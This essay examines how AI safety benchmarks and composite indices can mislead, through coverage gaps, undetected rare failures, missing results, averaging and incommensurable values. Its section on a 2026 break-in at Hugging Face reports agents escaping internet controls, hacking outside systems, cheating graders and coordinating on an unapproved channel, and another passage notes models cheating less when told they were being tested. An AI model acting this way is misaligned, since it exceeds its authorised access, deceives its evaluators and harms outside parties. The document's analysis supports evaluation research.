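| New ways to trigger risks that researchers already expect | 33 |
| Problems well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety risks | 5 |
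| Behaviour that nobody had foreseen | 2 |

The 170 benchmarks for known risks make up 81% of the total. That share doesn't measure how well the dangers are covered, because the count gives a widely used benchmark the same weight as an obscure one. It makes sense to test most often for known dangers, but anyone choosing components for a safety index will find few tests for anything else.

Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks document their blind spots, and the first of the paper's ten recommendations is that all of them should. The second is to search for new failures with more open-ended methods. The third is to treat familiar technical problems, such as a model's loss of accuracy on data unlike its training data, as safety problems.

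*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, proceedings of the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, 2025) reviews about 110 studies of benchmarking's shortcomings and groups the criticisms under nine headings, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. One of the studies found almost no benchmarks for corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Another compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians wanted from AI and found no benchmarks for the tasks they requested most urgently.

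Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected critical papers by following citations from one well-known critique, so their review can't show how common each fault is. But it does show that some gaps are hard to foresee. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it output several megabytes of its training data. Before then, a benchmark maker would have had little reason to include that request.

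Untested risks could change a model's score considerably. Suppose ten risks are equally important, and an index tests six of them on a scale where 100 is the worst result. A model averages 20 on those six, so its published score is 20. Its average over all ten could be as low as 0.6 × 20 = 12, if it scored 0 on the other four, or as high as 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52, if it scored 100 on them.

### Failures too rare for the test to find

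Suppose an evaluator runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the model fails in a share p of such situations, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when p is about 0.01. The evaluator can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. At a rate of 1%, a million uses of the same kind would produce about 10,000 failures.

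A handy approximation for the highest remaining rate is 3 divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The calculation holds only if the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 situations, each repeated ten times with the same outcome, they provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials.

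A test with no failures counts as zero in a risk index, the best possible score. A larger test might have found a 1% failure rate, but in an average of six tests that would have raised the index by only 0.17 points, so the 10,000 possible failures hardly affect the total whether or not they are detected.

The total also doesn't show how serious the failures are. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those justify the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The paper recommends that all of them do so. It also recommends that benchmark makers call their results observed frequencies rather than probabilities, and combine them with estimates of how often each situation arises in real use.

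The number of failures in deployment also depends on how often users make risky requests. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests of some risky kind. A service where one conversation in 100 contains such a request would have about 100 failures per million conversations. A service where one in 1,000 does would have about 10, even though both use a model with the same benchmark score.

Many benchmarks don't provide enough information to judge how precise their results are. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks in which no more than ten had run several evaluations or reported statistical significance.

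### Tests unlike the conditions of use

In 68% of the 210 safety benchmarks, the model answers a single message and the test ends. Agents, by contrast, may take hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step. A single-step test would put its failure rate at 0.1%. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in a task of 500 steps, the limit in AA-Briefcase, is

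1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

Real steps affect one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but the single-step result is a poor estimate of it.

Eriksson and colleagues found repeated complaints that safety tests use almost only English, that most benchmarks use only text, and that audits often ignore interactions between AI systems. They also describe a model that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to spot chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. Most of the images of collapsed lungs showed a drain, and the model's performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. The original score was therefore least reliable for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

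A score can also go out of date when a developer updates the model. Training that fixes one safety problem can worsen another or introduce new security weaknesses, so an index that combines results from before and after an update may not describe any single version of the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends recording the exact model version, settings, prompts and grader. It also recommends stating which harms a test covers and whose values define them, drawing test material from real conversations, and revising the test with people affected by those harms.

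The paper applies its advice to AIR-Bench, one of the four safety composites behind the AI Safety Index. AIR-Bench takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies, and the most complete of three earlier benchmarks covers only 71% of its detailed categories. But AIR-Bench tests models in single exchanges, and language models wrote most of its prompts, which people then reviewed. It covers an unusually broad range of rules but a much narrower range of the ways people use a model.

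Engineers often add a safety margin to allow for such differences, and the paper suggests doing the same with benchmark results by treating the measured failure rate as a lower bound on the rate in use. That assumption is a sensible precaution for planning, but it isn't always true. The six OpenAI models that Hsu and Arnesen studied failed more often in the test than in comparable real use.

### Models without results

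A model's test result may be missing because the developer left it out, but often the evaluator couldn't run the test. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. Testers also often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit.

The maker of an index has to skip a missing result, replace it with zero or estimate it. Qwen3.6 Max shows how much this choice matters. It has no result for attacks in the Risk Index, and its other five results add up to 281.6.

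| Treatment | Attack score used | Risk Index (lower is safer) | Rank of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the test | – | 56.3 | 5th |
| Count it as zero | 0 | 46.9 | 3rd |
| Use the average of the other seven models | 71.7 | 58.9 | 6th |
| Use the average of the four other models that answered nearly every virology question | 81.4 | 60.5 | 7th |

Qwen's published score leaves out the attack test, which has the same effect as assuming Qwen would have scored 56.3 on it, its average on the other tests. Only two of the seven models with a result scored higher than that, so Qwen's published score is probably too high.

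Counting a missing result as zero improves the model's score even more, because zero is the best score on this scale. On a capability index, where zero is the worst score, it would severely penalize the model. Some makers of composite scores may want such a penalty to discourage companies from withholding results, but it would be unfair to a company whose model the evaluator had no time to test.

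An estimate is usually the most sensible choice, but two reasonable estimates can give different ranks, as the last two rows of the table show. A maker can avoid false precision by also publishing the full range of possible totals, which for Qwen is 46.9 to 63.6.

### What an average hides within a covered area

An average can hide large differences even in areas a benchmark covers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 questions in ten languages. A language model labels each question by its subject and the skill it requires, among other things. By these labels, 65.1% of the English questions fall outside their benchmarks' advertised subjects, so a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its coverage.

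The researchers tested 15 open-weight models and compared pairs whose overall accuracy on the English questions differed by no more than five points. The median overall gap in these pairs was 1.24 points. They then calculated each pair's profile gap, which is the average gap across subjects regardless of which model was ahead in each. The median profile gap was 4.70 points.

The profile gap is larger because leads in opposite directions cancel out in an overall average. If one model is six points ahead in science and four points behind in art, the average gap is one point but the profile gap is five. Such reversals were common in BenchHub, where 29.5% of all model pairs swapped places between science and the art and sports category.

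The mix of questions behind a score can affect which model a buyer chooses. Qwen3-Next-80B led on a general mix of subjects, but Qwen3-30B came first on questions selected for a legal chatbot. The list of the top five models changed in all five applications the study tested.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a measure called Harmony to show whether a model's overall result represents its results across a benchmark. They first group questions that the model responds to in similar ways. Suppose there are k groups, with accuracy aᵢ on group i, which contains a share wᵢ of the questions, and overall accuracy μ. Then

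Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

Harmony = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Kᵢ is 1 when a group's accuracy matches the overall accuracy, and shrinks as the two move apart, at a rate set by b. Harmony runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the groups are similar in size and no group's accuracy is far from the overall accuracy.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 models. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, cutting more from the benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions. PubMedQA's original average had therefore depended heavily on its mix of questions.

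Harmony doesn't show how large the differences between groups are, because b grows with the spread of a model's results. With five groups of equal size, a model that scores 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 has a Harmony of 0.87. So does a model that scores 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70, although its results vary half as much. Readers therefore still need each group's results, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend examining. They add that a high value doesn't rule out narrow coverage, since Harmony is calculated only from the questions a benchmark contains.

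### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to find out what the agents could do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

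Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explained that the test, ExploitGym, has models write programs that exploit known security flaws. It measures a capability, not whether a model stays within its authorised limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the break-in: cheating to earn a higher reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents.

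The ExploitGym score couldn't show most of this. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An agent that stopped at an impossible task would have failed it, while one that cheated could have passed, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had found the answer.

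No component of the Risk Index or the Intelligence Index directly measured this combination of behaviours either. The Risk Index tests whether agents give in to attackers' instructions, but in July the agents were influencing one another. Two of its other tests measure deception and harm in text games, not on a shared computer network. AutomationBench-AA in the current Intelligence Index penalises broken guardrails, but only in office tasks. The closest published measurement is probably METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than any other public model it had tested. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the incident, but neither index includes METR's measure of cheating.

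A public index couldn't have scored the model mainly responsible anyway. In July, OpenAI (2026) described it as an internal research prototype never intended for release. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. An index that covers only released models gives no warning of such harm.

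The incident doesn't show that a better index would have prevented the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. It found this using monitors it had improved with lessons from the incident, so its earlier monitors might have missed the trend. The independent investigators can't settle the point, because OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

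### Can an incomplete index still rank models correctly?

Defenders of composite scores can reply that an index doesn't have to test everything to put models in the right order. An election poll, after all, can predict the winner without asking every voter. Suppose an index covers a share c of what matters, and model A leads model B by d points on that part. B is better overall only if its lead on the rest is greater than

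d × c / (1 − c)

If model A leads model B by 5 points on an index that covers 60% of what matters, B would need to lead by more than 7.5 points on the untested 40% to be better overall. If the index covers 90%, B would need to lead by more than 45 points on the remaining 10%.

Unlike pollsters, who choose voters at random, index makers choose tests that are available and practical to run. The reply therefore depends on B having no large advantage on the untested part, which is most plausible when models that do well on some tests also do well on others. There is good evidence of this for capabilities, including the median correlation of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between tests in different fields. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also gives the reply some support. It compared 1,000-question tests with different mixes of subjects and found that the broad order of the models could stay the same. Individual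 ranks still moved, with significant differences in 53.3% of the comparisons between mixes in English.

For safety, the assumption is much less well supported, because the four safety composites in the AI Safety Index agreed only loosely once Mistral was left out.

The reply also assumes that any difference between test conditions and real use affects the models about equally. Peralice's experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because telling models they were in a benchmark reduced cheating far more for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

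Even a correct ranking doesn't show how safe any model is. A hospital that chooses the safest of eight models still doesn't know whether that model makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand uses or once in a million.

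## The objection that some work cannot be reduced to a standard number

The maker of an index can fill gaps in coverage by adding tests, but some critics argue that certain kinds of work would be hard to score even if every part could be tested. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the company's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

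Critics who say "you can't put a number on it" may mean that the qualities that matter have no common measure, that a standard number leaves out the judgement needed to tell good work from bad in a particular place, or that measuring the work changes it. A critic can hold one of these views without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

### Goods with no common measure

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other, and improving one still wouldn't make it the better option. Suppose a student could become a lawyer or a clarinettist and thinks neither career is better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, but many people in the student's position still wouldn't think it was better.

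No single score can represent that judgement. If a scoring rule gives both careers the same number, the better-paid version of the legal career must score higher than the clarinet career. If it gives them different numbers, it ranks one above the other, though the student judges neither better.

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argues that things without a common unit can still be comparable. Mozart was plainly more creative than a talentless sculptor. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. She doubts that one small improvement could turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Since neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, she calls them "on a par".

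A composite can represent such cases if its maker accepts a range of weights. Suppose model A scores 80 for research and 50 for teaching, and model B scores 50 and 80. A panel accepts any research weight w from 40% to 60%. A's lead over B is

30w − 30(1 − w) = 60w − 30

which runs from −6 to +6, so the panel can't rank the two models. If an upgrade adds 2 points to both of A's scores, the new version clearly beats the old one, but its lead over B still runs from −4 to +8. An upgrade of 7 points on both would put A ahead under every weight the panel accepts.

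The lack of a common measure therefore rules out a complete ranking but leaves a partial one, in which large differences count and small ones often don't. Friendship is a harder case. Raz argues that part of being a friend is refusing to put a price on companionship, so naming one already damages the friendship. Few benchmark results are like that, but many people would refuse to say how many points of calibration make up for generating sexual images of children, and an average that includes both sets that number anyway.

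### The judgement that a number discards

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens define commensuration as turning different qualities into a common metric. Whoever does this has to decide which differences count, and the metric leaves out the others. Sometimes people understand their work or their home through those omitted differences.

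Espeland studied a plan for a dam in Arizona that would have flooded much of the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. Government analysts tried to include the Yavapai's losses in a systematic comparison of the options. Many Yavapai objected to the comparison itself, because they saw the land as part of who they were and not as an asset that could be replaced. The government eventually chose a plan without the dam.

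In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues similarly argue that no AI benchmark can represent a general ability, because each consists of particular items that particular people chose. Adding more items doesn't change that. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything. Researchers had treated ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE as measures of general progress in vision and language. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for well-defined tasks and studying systems in other ways too, such as audits and adversarial tests.

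Eriksson and colleagues, who began their review of benchmark criticism from that paper, also conclude that no benchmark is neutral, because its makers must decide what counts as safe, toxic or true. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the problem in ordinary workplaces. Most benchmarks use self-contained tasks with easily verified results. At work, goals change, tasks depend on other people, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished job was any good, so a marking scheme has to take one side.

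The objection is weak for a program that has to produce a known output, but much stronger for a research plan, where knowing which question is worth asking may be most of the skill.

### How measuring changes the work

In 1990 *U.S. News & World Report* began ranking American law schools every year. Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and in a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), drawing on observation and more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students. New students' test scores and earlier grades made up a little over a fifth of the ranking.

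Law schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores and away from those with the greatest need. Tracing graduates' jobs for the magazine took up time that careers staff could have used to advise students. Some schools admitted weaker applicants to part-time courses, whose students the magazine didn't count at the time, or gave their own graduates short-term jobs so that they would count as employed.

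The ranking also included a survey of schools' reputations. Few academics or judges know nearly 200 law schools, and Espeland and Sauder argue that many respondents therefore rely on earlier rankings. A school's rank then helps create the reputation that the next ranking measures.

Interviews can't show how law schools would have developed without a ranking, and tuition fees and the job market were changing too. But it's hard to see why a school would move weak applicants to courses the ranking didn't count, except to protect its rank. In 2022 Yale, which had come first every year, withdrew from the ranking and complained that it penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers. Other leading schools followed, and the magazine changed its formula.

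This goes further than Goodhart's law because nobody has to cheat. A dean may sincerely come to believe that a good law school is one with high test scores. Eriksson and colleagues cite similar arguments that AI benchmarks help shape the systems they measure, because developers train and adjust their models with the tests in mind.

### What happened when scientists resisted single numbers

Scientists have argued for decades about using single numbers to judge research. A journal's impact factor is the number of citations in one year to its articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles. Many universities came to use it when judging researchers who published in the journal.

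A group of editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment in December 2012. It recommends that institutions not use journal-based numbers to judge the quality of a single paper or to decide whether to hire, promote or fund a scientist. One reason is that a few papers attract most of a journal's citations. If one of a journal's ten papers gets 82 citations and the other nine get 2 each, the journal's impact factor is 10, five times the citation count of a typical paper. The Declaration recommends that assessors judge what a paper contains, state their criteria, and consider datasets, software and influence on policy as well.

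The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks and four colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, keeps numbers in a supporting role. Among its ten principles are that assessors should:

- judge individual researchers by reading their work,
- measure an institution against its own mission,
- allow for differences between fields,
- let the people they assess check the data,
- avoid false precision, such as impact factors with three decimal places.

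Thousands of organisations have signed the Declaration, but practice has changed slowly. McKiernan and colleagues (2019) examined promotion rules at 129 American and Canadian universities and found that 40% of the research-intensive ones still mentioned the impact factor. Most universities that mentioned it supported its use in at least one document. When Utrecht University dropped the impact factor from hiring and promotion in 2021, about 170 Dutch academics warned in an open letter that decisions would become more arbitrary. Their warning is hard to test because people disagree about what a good hiring decision looks like.

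Better evidence on how closely numbers match expert judgement comes from research assessment. A British review, *The Metric Tide* (2015), compared citation measures with expert panels' grades for individual papers and found only weak agreement. Traag and Waltman (2019) compared them for whole institutions, where errors on single papers partly cancel out, and found that they agreed quite well in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

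The evidence on changes in behaviour is mixed. In the 1990s Australia based part of its university funding on the number of publications. The Manifesto cites this as a warning, because output rose but the extra papers appeared in less-cited journals. Van den Besselaar and colleagues (2017) re-examined the case and found that the citation impact of Australian research had improved.

### An index of research done by AI

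In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own research work Claude does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had argued in June that public benchmarks can't show how far AI is speeding up AI development. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* also found existing evidence insufficient to measure the automation of AI research.

For the R&D Automation Index, Anthropic went through internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* It then rated research and engineering tasks on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint describe the levels that matter most here:

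| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, with no AI involvement |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without a person |

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so people were still closely directing at least 64% of the work. Nothing reached AL5. "Led" is narrower here than in ordinary English, because a person who leads research usually also chooses the question.

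The index measures the share of work above a line, which could differ greatly from the share of value. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks of equal size. It would lead 10% of the value if each of the other 74 tasks were worth three times as much as each task it leads, and 51% if each task it leads were worth three times as much as each of the others.

Speed is different again. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

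1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With p at 26%, research would be only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude's work were instant. But AI also helps with the other 74%. If it made that part 1.5 times as fast, research would be about twice as fast overall, so the same p is compatible with both speedups.

Because the index counts only work at AL4 or above, it also misses improvement that stays on one side of that threshold. It wouldn't change if Claude became twice as useful on tasks under close direction, but it could rise sharply if staff found they could hand over many tasks with slightly less direction.

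Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A constant error is unlikely to explain the rise. If the models had wrongly rated a tenth of collaborative tasks as "leads" in both months, the February figure would probably have been well above 1%. An error that grew between the two months would matter more, for example if Claude's agents had started describing their own contributions more fully.

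Other ways of measuring the same thing also have problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the claim in its title. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that AI sped up the company's work by about 1.55 times, as if every employee worked that much faster. A person can finish four times as many tasks without being four times as fast at the important ones, if many of the extra tasks were hardly worth doing before. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small, the wording was a problem, and people are bad at estimating such effects.

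METR later got much more access, including internal test results and about 15 interviews. It concluded that in October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes these findings, along with staff's statements to METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. One of METR's main pieces of evidence was a composite score, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That figure assumes that each point on the index represents the same amount of improvement.

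Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's presentation, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, reports the automation index alongside separate measures of oversight and computing power. Keeping them separate is sensible because no one has a good answer to how much oversight should offset a given amount of automation.

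### Every choice already makes a trade-off

People who refuse to put research and teaching on one scale still have to decide whom to hire. Suppose a committee prefers a candidate who is 10 points stronger than a rival in research and 4 points weaker in teaching. If its weights are consistent, a point of research counts for more than 0.4 points of teaching. A month later it rejects a candidate who is 10 points stronger in research and only 3 points weaker in teaching, so a point of research must count for less than 0.3 points of teaching. No set of weights fits both decisions. A written formula would have exposed the conflict and given the second candidate grounds for complaint.

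Raz and Chang can answer that choosing an option needn't express a belief that it is better. The student who becomes a lawyer may still think that life as a clarinettist would have been as good, and a committee can choose freely between two candidates who are on a par. The committee has to make trade-offs, but that doesn't mean there was a correct exchange rate for it to find.

### Formulas against experts

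The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as success in training or a return to crime. The rules did about as well as the experts or better in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies and found that mechanical rules were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Experts did substantially better in 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

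Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the weights in such a rule hardly need to be right. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes:

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
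| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by academic staff | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes gave each random weight the sign that made its component count in the right direction, then chose its size at random. Even the randomly weighted rules beat the average judge in every row. Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four rows, because weights fitted to a small sample also fit its noise.

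The last row compares the ratings of an admissions committee with a rule for graduate students at the University of Oregon. The rule used an entrance test, earlier grades and the quality of each student's previous college. The comparison is a little unfair to the committee because it covers only admitted students. The committee had already rejected the applicants it thought weakest, which narrows the range of its ratings. This narrower range probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the committee and the rule.

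Equal weights work well partly because the components tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two tests have the same spread, and one total counts them equally while another counts the first test double. If the tests have a correlation of 0.5, the two totals have a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between the totals is 0.95 if the tests are uncorrelated, and 0.87 if the tests have a correlation of −0.5.

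Experts also disagree with one another. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on about 26% of them, compared with about 35% if they had accepted the same share of papers at random. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citation counts for accepted papers, though the scores did predict citations for rejected papers.

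Specialists in AI risk disagree too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

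### When nobody agrees on the outcome

Dawes could compare judges with formulas because someone eventually recorded a diagnosis, a grade or a rating. Without such outcomes, he could not have measured the accuracy of either. A formula would still give the same answer every time, which is an advantage over two committees that disagree, but no one could tell if it was consistently wrong.

The outcome that a composite predicts can be subjective. In the Oregon case it was the opinion of academic staff who had come to know the students. Experts could likewise judge finished AI work after using it for some months, without knowing which model had produced it. If they largely agreed, evaluators could build a composite to predict their verdicts, and Dawes's result suggests it would have a good chance of predicting them better than a quick impression would.

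His result also depends on knowing whether a higher value of each component is good or bad. Higher grades predict success in graduate school, but a higher refusal rate can mean either a safer model or a less useful one. The weights matter more when components are only loosely related, as the safety composites in the AI Safety Index were.

The students in Dawes's data couldn't respond to his formula either. Suppose a component measures ability plus random error, each with a variance of 1. Its correlation with ability is 1/√2, or 0.71. If some developers then inflate their results more than others, and this adds a variance of 2, the correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.5. A judge whose ratings had a constant correlation of 0.6 with ability would be less accurate than the component before the inflation and more accurate after it. If every developer inflated its results by the same amount, their ranking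 wouldn't change.

Reactions of this kind make the evidence that a composite predicts well go out of date, so its maker has to check it again. They aren't a general reason to prefer experts, since researchers also learn to write for reviewers, and chatbots can learn to please human voters. Without a common measure, a composite can support only the comparisons that come out the same under all reasonable weights.

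The loss of local judgement can rule out using a composite score to judge the quality of work. If competent people can't agree, even afterwards, on which work was better, the score's maker has nothing to test the components against and can't find out whether the discarded details mattered. The score may still describe something real. The R&D Automation Index, for example, can show how Anthropic's staff divide their work with Claude. But to measure what that research is worth, Anthropic would first need a way of recognising valuable research, and its own scientists and outside experts would have to accept it.

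## When a composite score helps a decision

A composite score discards most of a model's profile, which does no harm if the full profile would have led to the same decision. Write x for a profile, S(x) for its score and a*(x) for the best action given everything in the profile. The score loses nothing for a decision if there is a rule f such that

a*(x) = f(S(x))

for every profile that could come up. So whenever two profiles have the same score, the same action must be best for both. Otherwise, someone who sees only the score will choose wrongly for one of them.

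Suppose a company uses a model for translation 60% of the time and for coding 40% of the time, and values every success equally. One model scores 80 on translation and 50 on coding, and another scores 60 and 80. Weighted by use, both total 68, so the company can pick either. If it then starts translating contracts and needs a translation score of at least 70, only the first model will do, and the company can't tell that from the composite score alone.

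A score that ranks models correctly is enough for picking the best one, but deciding whether a better model is worth its price also requires knowing the size of the gap in useful units. When a completed task saves $2 and the better model costs 50 cents more per task, the better model pays for itself only if it raises the success rate by more than 25 percentage points. A company can't tell whether a five-point lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index meets that threshold until someone converts the lead into success rates on the company's own tasks.

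### Matching the rule to how harm arises

When failures happen at random in ordinary use, expected harm is proportional to a weighted mean of the failure rates. Each weight is exposure (how often the situation arises) times severity (how much harm a failure causes).

For example, an airline's chatbot handles a million conversations. In 50,000 of them, a passenger asks about baggage, and a wrong answer costs $10. In 500, a passenger asks about travelling with a medical condition, and a wrong answer costs $2,000.

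| | Baggage | Medical | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure × severity | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | | | |
| Model X fails | 2% | 8% | 5% | 6.0% | $90,000 |
| Model Y fails | 10% | 2% | 6% | 4.7% | $70,000 |

X does better on the plain mean, but Y costs the airline less. Medical questions should get two-thirds of the weight, even though they are a hundred times rarer than the other questions.

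Attackers choose situations deliberately. If they can find the weakest point and a successful attack on any target would do equal harm, the outcome depends only on the worst component, and improving the others doesn't help. If the harms differ, the outcome depends on the component with the largest product of failure rate and severity.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) gives average and worst-case safety scores for 18 models, where higher is safer. The tests used 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Each item was varied by changing its wording, tone or framing, asking the model to reconsider, or placing the item in a simulated workplace. The average score counts all these versions, while the worst-case score averages each item's lowest result.

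| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Llama, Gemma and Qwen have about the same average score, but Llama's worst-case score is about 14 points lower than the other two. Across all 18 models, scores fell by 15 to 37 points in the worst case. Some of that drop is noise, because the lowest of several results tends to be low even if the model handles every version of a request equally well. But an attacker who can keep rewording a request benefits from the noise too.

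The worst-case score fits an attacker who wants one particular thing and can choose how to ask for it. An attacker who would accept any kind of damage would also choose the item on which the model is weakest, so averaging across items would understate the danger.

Other harms require several things to go wrong in sequence, so a composite score should multiply the probabilities of each step. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an "uplift model" that combines attacks on safeguards, tests of dangerous capability and an analysis of likely attackers to estimate how far the safeguards would deter real misuse. Such a model needs many uncertain inputs, but it produces a quantity that a decision-maker can use, which an average of percentages rarely does.

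### A release gate

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it fails in less than 5% of trials on each of five hazards.

| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 | Hazard 3 | Hazard 4 | Hazard 5 | Mean | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 20% | 4.8% | No |
| Model Q | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% | Yes |

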